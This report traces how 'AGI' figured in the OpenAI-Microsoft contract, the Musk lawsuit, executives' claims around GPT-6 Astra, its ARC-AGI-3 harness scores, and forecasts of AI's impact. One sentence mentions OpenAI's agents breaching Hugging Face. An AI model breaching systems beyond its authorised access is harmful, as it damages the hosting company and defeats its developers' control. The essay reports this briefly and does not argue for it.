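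Microsoft now had less to lose if OpenAI built AGI. It kept its licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI, and received a stake of roughly 27 per cent, worth about $135 billion, so it would share in the profits. If the panel verified AGI, Microsoft would still lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last until 2030, and the revenue-sharing agreement would end. Its exclusive rights, including the rule that outside developers could reach OpenAI's models only through Microsoft's Azure cloud, also lasted only "until" AGI.

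OpenAI therefore still gained from an early finding that AGI had been reached, and Microsoft from a late one. OpenAI was paying Microsoft 20 per cent of its revenue, so each year's delay was worth $2 billion to Microsoft for every $10 billion of OpenAI's annual revenue. But OpenAI could no longer end the payments by itself. It could start the process, the panel could stop it, and Microsoft could do neither, at least according to the published terms.

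The announcement tied different terms to different triggers. The revenue share and the research rights depended on the panel verifying AGI. Another term limited the size of any models Microsoft built with OpenAI's technology "prior to AGI being declared". If OpenAI had declared AGI and the panel had rejected the claim, those limits might have ended while the payments continued. The full contract may deal with this.

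Neither company named the panel's members or criteria. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* noted that Altman and Nadella, who discussed the deal on a joint podcast, did not share a definition themselves. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* objected that the companies with the most at stake were making the decision. That objection seems only half right, because the two had opposite interests, and a panel acceptable to both would have had some claim to fairness. The missing criteria were the bigger problem. In Sources' *OpenAI goes to court as AGI loses its meaning*, the journalist Alex Heath wrote that the arrangement looked like "a recipe for a nasty lawsuit".

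On 27 February 2026, the companies said in a joint statement that the contract's definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether it had been achieved were unchanged. They dropped the clause two months later.

### April 2026: dates instead of AGI

On 27 April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced new terms with Microsoft that did not mention AGI. Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI pays Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue as before until 2030, up to an undisclosed total cap, and these payments are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft has stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own sales of OpenAI's models. OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud company.

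Willison took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause was no longer in effect, as did Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026). Brockman later confirmed this at Astra's launch, telling reporters that the term AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract.

At least under this agreement, neither company now gains from an early or late declaration of AGI. Microsoft gave up exclusivity and got payments that OpenAI can't end by announcing a breakthrough. OpenAI got a cap on those payments and the freedom to use other clouds. The immediate cause of the change was commercial. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* cites a report that OpenAI planned to sell its products through Amazon Web Services, and that Microsoft thought this might break their contract. Heath concluded that access to more computing power was worth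 more to OpenAI "than whatever AGI meant".

This is good evidence of what the clause was worth to OpenAI in 2026, but weaker evidence of how close OpenAI thought it was to AGI, because the right it gave up had already shrunk. Before October 2025, a declaration of AGI could have cut Microsoft off from new technology altogether. By April 2026, it would mainly have ended Microsoft's exclusivity, its access to research methods and some payments that had to stop eventually anyway.

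### Did Amazon's money depend on AGI?

Press reports in early 2026 suggested that Amazon would make part of its investment in OpenAI only if OpenAI reached AGI or went public. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, describes Amazon's plan to invest $50 billion, and Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* counts the same $50 billion in a funding round that OpenAI closed in March. Neither article mentions the condition, but this doesn't rule it out, since investors often pay in stages and news summaries tend to give only the total. The claim is best treated as unconfirmed.

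If the reports were right, OpenAI would be paid for reaching AGI under this condition, whereas Microsoft's clause would have cut Microsoft off. OpenAI could also get the money by listing its shares, which would be easier because anyone can check whether a company has done so. It was already preparing for a listing, which Tom's Hardware expected in late 2026 or in 2027. With that alternative, OpenAI would have little reason to fight over whether it had reached AGI.

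### Why sign a contract that nobody can interpret?

Lawyers often use vague terms on purpose, and there is a standard economic explanation. Exact wording costs time and money before anyone signs, while vague wording costs money only if the parties later quarrel. Let $D$ be the extra cost of drafting an exact term, $p$ the probability of a dispute over the vague one, and $L$ the cost of that dispute. Vague wording is cheaper when

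$$D > pL.$$

Suppose an exact definition would cost $2 million to negotiate, and a vague one carries a 5 per cent risk of a $20 million dispute. The expected cost of the dispute is $1 million, so the vague definition is cheaper. If the risk were 50 per cent and the dispute would cost $1 billion, the expected cost would be $500 million, and an exact definition would be worth far more than $2 million.

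The law professors Albert Choi and George Triantis took this further in *Strategic Vagueness in Contract Design* (2010). They studied company takeovers, where a buyer can usually withdraw if the target suffers a "material adverse change" before the deal closes. The parties could write a number instead, such as a 20 per cent fall in profits, but they rarely do. Choi and Triantis argued that the cost of a lawsuit can be useful because it discourages the buyer from suing over small problems, and that the prospect of a lawsuit gives the seller a reason to look after the business. A single number is cheaper to enforce, but it can miss serious harm, and the seller may be able to manipulate it.

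The first part of this theory fits the AGI clause well. In 2019 a dispute seemed unlikely, and an exact definition of AGI was probably impossible. As the investments grew and the models improved, both $p$ and $L$ went up, and the companies responded as the theory predicts. They added a number in 2023 and a panel in 2025, which seemed likely to settle a dispute more cheaply than a trial. In 2026 they replaced the term with calendar dates. The companies had some of the trouble of a dispute even without a lawsuit between them, since the 2025 negotiations took most of a year and reportedly caused considerable tension.

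The second part fits the AGI clause badly. In a takeover, both sides know that a court decides whether a material adverse change has happened. Under the original AGI clause, OpenAI decided whether it had reached AGI, and Microsoft would have had to persuade a court to overrule it. The vagueness gave OpenAI a threat to use against Microsoft, whether or not its models were any good, rather than a reason to treat Microsoft well.

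We also can't tell from the theory what the negotiators had in mind. A sensible company would have signed a vague clause in 2019 whether it wanted room to manoeuvre later or had no better definition.

### Musk v. OpenAI

In early 2024 Musk sued OpenAI in a California state court for abandoning its founding purpose, arguing in part that GPT-4 was already AGI. Freethink's *Elon Musk sues OpenAI and claims it has achieved AGI* reported that he asked for a "judicial determination" that it was, which OpenAI's board had not made and which would have put GPT-4 outside Microsoft's licence. As evidence, the complaint, reproduced in HackerNoon's *OpenAI sued by Elon Musk for violating non-profit charter*, quotes Microsoft's own scientists as saying GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as an "early (yet still incomplete) version" of an AGI system.

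The words in brackets made this a poor argument for Musk, since an incomplete version of something is not normally the thing itself. He did have some support from the Google DeepMind paper on levels of AGI, which had classed ChatGPT and its rivals as "Emerging" AGI, the lowest of its general levels. But that paper grades AGI by level, and a judge deciding whether Microsoft's licence covered GPT-4 would have needed a yes-or-no answer. Freethink doubted that a court or jury could give one.

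OpenAI called Musk's lawsuit "frivolous" and "incoherent", according to Fortune (2024). The two sides took the opposite positions from those their public statements might suggest. OpenAI was trying to build AGI but had an interest in denying that it had done so, at least while it needed Microsoft. Musk, who had founded a rival company the year before, wanted the court to find that OpenAI had built it.

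Musk dropped that case in June 2024 and sued again in federal court in August. In its reply, filed in April 2025, OpenAI (2025) described AGI as AI "with the ability to outperform humans". That description omits autonomy, economic value and the word "most", which were all in its contract with Microsoft. The passage was introducing OpenAI, so it didn't need a precise definition.

By the time the trial began, Musk's case had narrowed to broken promises about a charity. Jury selection started in Oakland on 27 April 2026, the same day OpenAI and Microsoft dropped their AGI clause. The Information's *AGI Is the Elephant in the Musk v. OpenAI Courtroom* (2026) described AGI as "ever-present" but never directly addressed at the trial. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told jurors that it was not a technical case. She also stopped both sides from going into detail about the dangers of AGI, because the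 question was whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust.

The evidence shows more about who would control AGI than about what the word meant. In June 2015 Altman proposed to Musk that a foundation should own the technology and that five people should decide how to use it in unclear cases. Musk replied, "Agree on all." By 2017 they were quarrelling over board seats and shares. That August, Musk's adviser Shivon Zilis told him that Brockman and Sutskever would not give up their demand for an "ironclad" agreement that no single person would have absolute control of AGI. The founders could argue about this without defining AGI because they all imagined a machine so powerful that it would obviously be AGI, but the contract with Microsoft had to cover less obvious machines.

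Sutskever, who had voted with the board to dismiss Altman in November 2023 and then voted to bring him back, also testified. A report he had written for the other directors accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment that was "not conducive" to developing safe AGI. The board, which had the power to declare that OpenAI had reached AGI, relied partly on this report when it dismissed him, but it did not claim that OpenAI had done so.

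On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Their role was advisory, but the judge accepted the verdict as her own and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the jury did not rule on the merits of Musk's complaint. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives the cut-off dates for the three claims as August 2021, November 2021 and August 2022. All three fall before OpenAI released GPT-4, so the verdict did not depend on whether GPT-4 was AGI.

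Musk called the result a technicality and said he would appeal. The judge thought an appeal would be difficult because the jury had decided a question of fact, and she said she had been ready to dismiss the case on the spot. Even a successful appeal would concern a charity's obligations and when Musk learned of them. He no longer needs a ruling that any model is AGI, and Microsoft's licence no longer depends on one.

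## Do the leaders say AGI has arrived?

Altman twice said that OpenAI had built AGI, or nearly had, while the company's contract with Microsoft still contained the AGI clause. These remarks were much looser than the formal declaration the contract then required from OpenAI, which a panel of experts had to verify.

### The claims before Astra

Altman made the first statement on the Big Technology Podcast in late 2025, while proposing that people agree on a meaning for superintelligence. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"* quotes him as saying, "We've got it wrong with AGI, we never defined that." He suggested that everyone agree that AGI "kinda went whooshing by", and went on: "okay, fine, we built AGIs". He also called the present a "fuzzy period" in which people disagree about whether it has happened. He did not name a model or a test.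 His complaint that AGI was never defined was odd, since OpenAI had published a definition in 2018 and its contract with Microsoft contained nearly the same words.

Early in 2026 Altman told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later he said he had meant this as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one", and that AGI would still take "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs". techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI* reports both remarks. Nadella did not think AGI was anywhere close, according to Lalwani's *Sam Altman Interview Highlights 2026* (2026). That spring Brockman also spoke of AGI as still to come. In Kantrowitz's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, he treats the debate about how far text models could go as settled, saying "it is going to go to AGI".

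Huang first claimed in March 2026 that AGI had been achieved, and the claim depended heavily on the question. The podcaster Lex Fridman asked him whether an AI "that's able to essentially do your job" was five, ten, fifteen or twenty years away. Fridman defined the job as starting, growing and running a successful technology company worth more than a billion dollars. "I think it's now," Huang replied. "I think we've achieved AGI."

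In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, Huang explains why he said AGI had been "achieved". Fridman's test required a billion dollars, but Huang pointed out that "you didn't say forever". An AI agent might write a little app that a few billion people used for 50 cents each, and the business might fold soon afterwards. Two billion customers at 50 cents would make $1 billion, but only in sales, and few people would call a company that folds so quickly successful. Huang described this as possible, so by "achieved" he meant something that had not happened yet. He then put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at "zero percent". Running Nvidia is Huang's job, so he had answered no to Fridman's original question.

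In July Altman claimed more than AGI when he said on the Relentless podcast, "We are now in the singularity" (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO on AI surpassing human intelligence*, 2026). *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) explains the singularity as the threshold at which AI surpasses humans. It also cites an expert who disagreed that this had been proved by OpenAI's own agents breaching Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, that month. If Altman meant that threshold, he had the order backwards, because in August he told TIME that OpenAI would reach AGI by the end of the year. He may instead have meant a slow process that starts before AGI. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, discusses a similar idea in *OpenAI's Joshua Achiam* (Achiam and Jaffee, 2026), where he says he believes society may have entered an AGI era without fully noticing.

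On Nvidia's earnings call on 26 August, Ben Reitzes, an analyst at Melius Research, noted that OpenAI had said it could reach AGI by the end of the year and asked how that would affect demand. Huang replied that demand would "inflect further" (NVIDIA, *Q2 2027 Earnings Call*, 2026). He said agents already update their own written instructions after each run and do better the next time, so "for many tasks, we could say that we've already achieved AGI". He called such milestones "kind of senseless at this point" and thought what mattered to the industry was that AI did useful work profitably.

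"AGI for many tasks" is a strange phrase, because the G stands for general. Huang may have meant that agents can now do so many kinds of tasks that the remaining gaps don't matter. That is a reasonable view, but it differs from saying that agents have reached AGI.

Altman was still hedging in the week of Astra's launch. On 1 September, in the first episode of the Sources podcast, he suggested that AGI was "sort of" here, or "close, at least". The next day he told Axios (2026) that Astra's ability to invent new things was very like AGI.

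### The launch of Astra, and who disagreed

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and Brockman was more definite than Altman had been. "For me personally, I do think we're there," he told reporters, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. He left readers to decide for themselves whether the model qualified. He expected people to look back in a couple of years and date AGI to about this time, and added, "I think it might be about this model." He closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

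His main reason was that Astra can operate a computer by itself, filling in forms and working through spreadsheets without special software to connect it to them. He also told Fortune (2026) and other outlets that he had once expected AGI to come in one big moment, but that it had come piece by piece.

Brockman stated a personal belief and did not commit OpenAI to it. The body of OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model "the world's most intelligent and aligned" and never calls it AGI. The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) left his qualifications out of its headline but quoted them in the article.

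On 6 September, eleven days after calling such milestones senseless, Huang posted "AGI has arrived" on social media. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI companies, replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". The research firm Forrester recounts the exchange in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, which agrees with Huang that AGI has arrived and with Marcus that Huang didn't define it.

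Hassabis implicitly disagrees, since in October, a month after the launch, he was forecasting AGI for 2028 or 2029. NDTV also reports that he thinks people have diluted the definition of AGI and that some of the hype comes from companies' need to raise money. According to the same opinion piece, LeCun dismisses as nonsense the idea of reaching AGI by scaling up today's language models.

Researchers outside the companies gave other reasons for doubt. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that he would "eat my hat" if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet or use vast computing power to answer simple questions. Bach's objection is about how efficiently a machine learns, so a list of completed tasks could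 not answer it. The benchmark that OpenAI cited for Astra is at least meant to measure learning efficiency.

### The ARC-AGI-3 scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games published by the ARC Prize Foundation. Players get no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve every game. The scoring accounts for how many actions a player needs, so it roughly measures how much experience the player needs to learn. To set a human standard, the foundation tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who finished each level.

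Astra got two very different scores, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent. The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and specifically from what each harness let the model remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes them:

- The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. Between moves, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down.
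- The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's own developer designed. In Astra's case it preserved the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations to make room.

Astra's scores at different reasoning settings show how much memory mattered. They ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent on the Standard harness but never fell below 96.7 per cent on the Provider Adapter, even with reasoning set to "none". It seems Astra could solve nearly all the games but often lost track of what it had worked out on the Standard harness.

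OpenAI had already argued that the Standard harness was unfair. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, solving all six levels of a game. No frontier model on the official leaderboard had passed the first level. The argument has some force, since a person playing the game does not forget their reasoning after every move. But ARC Prize thinks that a future AGI should manage under the Standard conditions, and only a common harness allows a fair comparison between companies.

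At the launch, OpenAI set Astra's 99.9 per cent beside 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A footnote mentioned that Astra had used OpenAI's harness, but Sol's score came from the Standard one. The Next Web acknowledged in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its launch coverage had repeated the comparison without the caveat. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent and Sol 7.8. If OpenAI's settings also tripled Sol's score, it would have reached about 23 per cent against Astra's 99.9. The improvement is large in either case. The earlier GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

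On the Provider Adapter harness, Astra also needed fewer actions than the human median on 96 per cent of levels. This surprised the foundation, which had expected people to stay more efficient even after machines could finish the games.

ARC Prize still wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it launched the benchmark, it had already said that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and a definite end, unlike most of life. ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". His wording allows that a later test could provide that evidence, and the foundation is already considering how to measure open-ended invention.

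### Astra against the leaders' own definitions

Neither Brockman nor Huang defined AGI when they announced its arrival, but they and the other leaders had given many definitions before. The table applies those definitions to Astra. "Undecidable" means the published evidence doesn't settle whether Astra meets the definition, either because nobody has run the comparison or because the definition lacks a threshold.

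| Definition | Does Astra meet it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter: outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Undecidable, probably not | No job-by-job comparison with people |
| OpenAI: "generally smarter than humans" | Undecidable | No measure of "smarter" |
| Altman (2023): a median person one could hire | Undecidable | Depends on the job and on learning over months |
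| Altman (February 2025): human-level problem solving in many fields | Met | High scores in several sciences |
| Altman (August 2026): invention, above all | Undecidable | Real discoveries, but no stated amount |
| Huang (2023): passes tests of normal human intelligence | Met | Same scores |
| Fridman's question to Huang (2026): builds a billion-dollar company | Undecidable | No published attempt |
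| Hassabis: all human cognitive abilities | Not met | Does not learn continually |
| Zuckerberg (2024): breadth | Undecidable | He declined to set a threshold |
| Nadella (2025): world economy growing at 10 per cent | Not met | Growth is nowhere near that |
| Musk (2024): smarter than the smartest human | Undecidable | No broad comparison with the best people |
| LeCun: human-level ability, especially in the physical world | Not met | No evidence of physical skill |

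The Charter's definition matters most for OpenAI. Astra works through a computer, so it can't do physical jobs unless someone connects it to a capable robot. Even if it beat people at every desk job, whether it met the definition would depend on counting pay or hours, as in the town of 100 workers. OpenAI has not shown that Astra beats people at every desk job. It scored 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam, a test of computer use, 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench and 40.9 per cent on OpenAI's internal data science tasks. The launch post gives no human scores for any of them. A score of 41 per cent could be better than a trained employee would manage if the tasks are hard, or unacceptably low if they are routine.

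Altman's "median human that you could hire" definition requires comparing Astra with a colleague. Some employers have tried Astra, and the launch post quotes praise from the trading firm Jane Street and from Harvey, which makes software for lawyers. But OpenAI chose the quotes, and both customers were comparing Astra with other models, mainly its predecessor. Forrester points out that Astra loses what it learns during a session when the session ends, and that today's models don't adapt to a person's preferences over months. A firm would probably accept this in a contractor hired for a week, but less readily in a permanent employee.

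The evidence for invention is better. Some prime numbers, such as 11 and 13, are close together, and mathematicians want to know how small a gap keeps recurring however far one counts. For over a decade the best proven upper limit was 246. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently lowered it to 240, and Astra helped lower it to 186. Astra also improved part of a formula about unusually large gaps that had not changed for more than 80 years. These results are new, so Astra did more than repeat what it had read. But Altman never specified how much invention would count, in how many fields, or with how much human help, and people may have done much of the work on the 186 result.

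Of the leaders' definitions, Hassabis's most clearly implies that AGI has not arrived. It requires a system to keep learning from experience, and a system that writes notes for itself within a task does only part of that. His Einstein test can't show whether Astra is AGI, because Astra's training data already included material on general relativity.

The ARC-AGI-3 comparison doesn't show whether AI meets Musk's definition, because it used the median member of the public as its baseline, and the smartest person alive would presumably need fewer actions.

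Astra easily meets Altman's definition of February 2025 and Huang's of 2023. Find Way's *Jensen Huang’s definition of AGI says a lot* (2026) recalls that Huang defined AGI as software that passes tests approximating normal human intelligence at a reasonably competitive level, and that he expected it within five years. By that standard his forecast was right. But earlier models met these definitions too. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Astra scored 96.0 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 94.6. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which came out two days before Astra, beat it by 65.7 to 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined score from several tests, in OpenAI's own table. Anyone who calls Astra AGI because of its general test results has to say the same of Fable 5.1, and probably of several older models.

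So the definitions that Astra clearly meets don't explain why AGI would have arrived in September 2026. A definition that stressed computer use, as Brockman did at the briefing, would fit the date better, but none of the definitions in the table singles out that ability.

### What the declarations changed

No money or contractual rights are known to have changed hands because of these remarks. OpenAI and Microsoft had removed AGI from their agreement four months before the launch. If Brockman had spoken a year earlier, Microsoft's lawyers would have had to consider whether a company president's personal belief counted as a declaration by the board.

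Regulators did not react to the word either, and neither the US nor the EU system depends on whether a company says it has built AGI. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 lets developers give government agencies access to a model for up to 30 days before a broad release. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models it covers, using classified tests. Brockman told reporters that the government had not asked for any changes to Astra. The Next Web's launch report noted that it had no power to, because the order is voluntary and rules out any licensing or approval requirement. In the European Union, the Commission has been able to evaluate models since 2 August, but only once they are on the market, and only if documentation is missing or its scientific panel issues an alert.

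TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says AGI doesn’t really matter* argues that regulators are better off not using AGI as a trigger. A fake recording of a relative begging for money does the same harm whether or not the software behind it is AGI, and companies can redefine the term to suit their latest model.

OpenAI did act on a different label, the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework, which ties dangerous capabilities to safeguards. A model reaches this level when it can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without step-by-step human help. After deciding that Astra had reached it, OpenAI delayed the release for more safety testing, restricted the strongest cyber abilities to a small group of trusted testers, and made the public version refuse to write even demonstration attacks.

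The "Critical" label therefore has at least rough answers to all four questions about operational content, although OpenAI is both the developer and the judge. Brockman's "AGI era" has none, and OpenAI had no plan tied to it. In mid-2026, OpenAI described "the transition to the post-AGI world" as still to come, alongside a goal of having AI do a significant fraction of its research by March 2028.

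## What does it mean to say AGI will matter less than people think?

If Brockman was right that AGI arrived in September 2026, little happened when it did, which is roughly what Altman had predicted. On 4 December 2024, Andrew Ross Sorkin interviewed Altman at the DealBook Summit, The New York Times's annual business conference. Altman guessed that AGI would come "sooner than most people in the world think" and that "it will matter much less". Heath reported for The Verge that Altman also said a lot of the safety concerns OpenAI and others had expressed "actually don't come at the AGI moment". Altman said the world would mostly carry on, and a "long continuation" would lead from AGI to superintelligence. He expected superintelligence to be "more intense than people think", according to Best of AI's *OpenAI CEO Altman* (2024), which summarises Variety's report.

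Altman had been playing AGI down for most of that year. At Davos in January he said it would "change the world much less than we all think" and would also change jobs less than people think, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI's Sam Altman says human-level AI is coming*. But in a Stanford interview, recorded in Stanford eCorner's *The Subtle Dangers of AGI* (2024), he worried that people would overlook AGI's subtle dangers and that society might not adapt quickly enough.

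"Matter much less" could mean that AGI is an arbitrary point on a smooth path, so nothing special happens there. It could mean that AI changes the economy slowly because people and firms adopt it slowly. Or it could mean that the serious dangers begin later, with superintelligence. Altman has suggested all three. Each could be true without the others, and they have different consequences for a company that has made safety promises about AGI.

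### A smooth curve

On 2 June 2025, Altman told Snowflake's business customers that the question of what AGI is mostly doesn't matter. According to AI Magazine, he reasoned that existing systems already exceeded what most people would have called AGI five years earlier. He was more interested in superhuman abilities. BigDATAwire (2025) quotes him describing an ideal system as "a very tiny model that has superhuman reasoning capabilities" and can use every tool imaginable.

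Eight days later he published *The Gentle Singularity* on his blog. The word AGI appears in it once, in brackets. The post begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." (An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole from which nothing returns.) Most of the rest is calmer. Altman expected people in the 2030s to still love their families and swim in lakes, and he wrote that "the singularity happens bit by bit".

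His argument rests on the shape of a curve that "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". An exponential curve does behave like this. If capability $C$ doubles every $T$ years, then over any period of $s$ years

$$\frac{C(t+s)}{C(t)} = 2^{s/T},$$

and the starting date $t$ has dropped out. With a doubling every year, people in 2020, 2025 and 2030 all find that AI five years ahead is 32 times as capable as theirs, and AI five years back was 32 times less so. No date on the curve is special, so someone who labels one of them "AGI" is making an arbitrary choice.

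One weakness of the argument is that Altman also described a process that would speed up the trend. He thought AI could help researchers do a decade's work in a year or even a month, and called the present stage "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that improves AI. If that happens, the doubling time shrinks and the future is no longer a scaled-up version of the past. Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, took the event horizon to be this point, where AI begins to improve itself.

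A smooth rise in ability can also have sudden effects. Suppose a machine does a share $s$ of the tasks in a job and a person does the rest. One person can then produce $1/(1-s)$ times as much as before, which is twice as much when the machine does half the tasks, ten times as much at 90 per cent, and a hundred times as much at 99 per cent. When the machine does every task, the firm no longer needs a person for the job, so the last percentage point makes the biggest difference to the worker even though it may be a small technical step.

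If progress is smooth, a safety promise that takes effect only at AGI is badly designed, and developers should add safeguards in steps as models improve. OpenAI drew a further conclusion in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025). It said it had once expected AGI to arrive suddenly, and so had held back GPT-2, an early language model, out of caution. It now saw the first AGI as one point in a series, and thought the best way to make each system safe was to learn from releasing the one before.

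That policy requires small steps between releases as well as a smooth long-run trend. Astra's jump over its predecessor on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that the steps aren't always small.

### Slow adoption

Two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, made an independent case for slow effects in *AGI is not a milestone*, published by AI as Normal Technology in May 2025. They argue that the atomic bomb was a good goal for the Manhattan Project because its explosion was unmistakable and its effects were immediate. They don't expect AGI to have an unmistakable arrival or immediate effects.

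In their view, people could only recognise AGI in hindsight, because whether a machine meets a definition like the one in OpenAI's Charter depends as much on the world as on the machine. For example, whether an AI outperforms medical researchers depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people, so no laboratory test can settle the question.

The effects will be slow because firms have to develop useful products, retrain staff and reorganise, and governments have to write new rules. Electricity, computers and the internet all took decades to spread. Even in the Industrial Revolution, growth averaged less than 3 per cent a year, and it was remarkable because it lasted so long. Narayanan later found an example of slow adoption in Altman's own figures, which O'Reilly quotes. Fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's free users, and fewer than 7 per cent of paying ones, were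 using its strongest feature, the reasoning models, on a given day.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is what people allow it to do. A very capable system with no access to a bank's computers can't move the bank's money. They therefore reject the idea that people lose control at some level of capability, and they see no reason for a company's announcement of AGI to change anyone's safety measures. The useful duties would fall on whoever decides how much access and supervision an AI gets. They make an exception for AI that could improve itself without limit, because progress might then be sudden. They want early-warning systems for self-improvement, which might come before or after AGI.

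The main dispute is over how AI will learn the difficult last part of a job. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan argued that AI will often have to learn this part inside real organisations, which limits the speed of adoption. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, asked what would happen if AI got better at applying lessons from fields with plenty of data to new jobs. If it could do that well, each job would need much less learning on site, and adoption could be far quicker than it was for electricity.

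Even if Narayanan is right, his argument covers lawful uses better than criminal ones. A bank has to satisfy regulators, auditors and staff to have AI keep its accounts, while a thief needs only one working copy of the AI to empty them.

### Danger later

By November 2025, OpenAI's policy advice reflected the view that the danger comes later. In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), OpenAI predicted that daily life would feel "surprisingly constant" and wanted "minimal additional regulatory burdens" on almost all uses of AI at roughly the current level. It called the risks of superintelligent systems "potentially catastrophic". It wrote that research might help the world decide whether the whole field should slow down as AI got closer to improving itself, but it didn't specify the level at which the field should do so.

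On this view, duties triggered by AGI begin too early. The Charter's promise to stop competing with a careful rival that is close to AGI also looks odd, because a company that expects AGI to arrive without much disruption has little reason to stop trying to build it first.

Critics think this makes the danger always seem to lie in the future. The writer Scott Alexander raised a version of this objection in 2023, in Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*. He compared OpenAI to an oil company that promises to behave perfectly once climate change becomes a crisis, but keeps pumping while it waits for "some final apocalyptic proof". Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, was harsher. He told Goldman that Altman dismissed the term AGI to avoid regulation, like a cocaine salesman who says it is unclear whether cocaine is really a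 drug. Steven Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, was less concerned with motives and told her that AI smarter than any human is dangerous "whatever you call this".

OpenAI could reply that it has postponed the duty rather than abolished it. That would be a good answer if superintelligence were easier to recognise than AGI, but nobody has agreed on how to recognise either. The smooth curve also weakens this reply, because if there is no sharp line at AGI, there is probably none at superintelligence, and the danger grows all the way along. Someone can consistently believe that the risk grows smoothly and becomes catastrophic only near the top, but they need a way to measure how far up the curve a model is.

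### Did OpenAI contradict itself?

OpenAI sounded much more worried in February 2023, when it warned in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that AGI would bring "serious risk of misuse, drastic accidents, and societal disruption". It wrote that it would operate as if the risks of AGI and its successors were existential, and that it was becoming more cautious as its systems got closer to AGI. That May, Altman told the US Senate that if the technology went wrong, "it can go quite wrong". Beebom's *Sam Altman Downplays AGI Risks; Now Warns About Superintelligence* compares these warnings with the DealBook interview and calls the change a flip-flop.

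That seems about half right. OpenAI had already written in 2023 that the first AGI would be "just a point along the continuum of intelligence", and had linked "grievous harm to the world" to a misaligned superintelligent AGI. So neither the idea of gradual progress nor the idea that the worst danger comes later was new in 2024. What changed was the view of AGI itself. In 2023 OpenAI treated it as a reason for growing caution and a likely source of accidents and disruption. In 2024 Altman said that many of the concerns did not apply when AGI arrived.

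A weaker meaning of AGI could explain some of this. The 2023 text defined AGI as AI "generally smarter than humans", and The New York Times (2024) episode page for the DealBook interview described it as "a machine that can do anything the human brain can do". The world would be very unlikely to carry on as before with such machines, but it might if AGI only matched the median co-worker Altman has described.

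But the definition doesn't explain everything, because OpenAI was soon making enormous claims for AGI again. In its 2025 text on safety, it expected the post-AGI world to be "more different from today's world than today's is from the 1500s", and it expected the transformation to start within a few years. This fits the DealBook remark only if Altman meant that AGI would matter much less at first. In that case, even if AGI did no harm in its first year, it would still be necessary to prepare for its later effects.

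### What happened in 2025 and 2026

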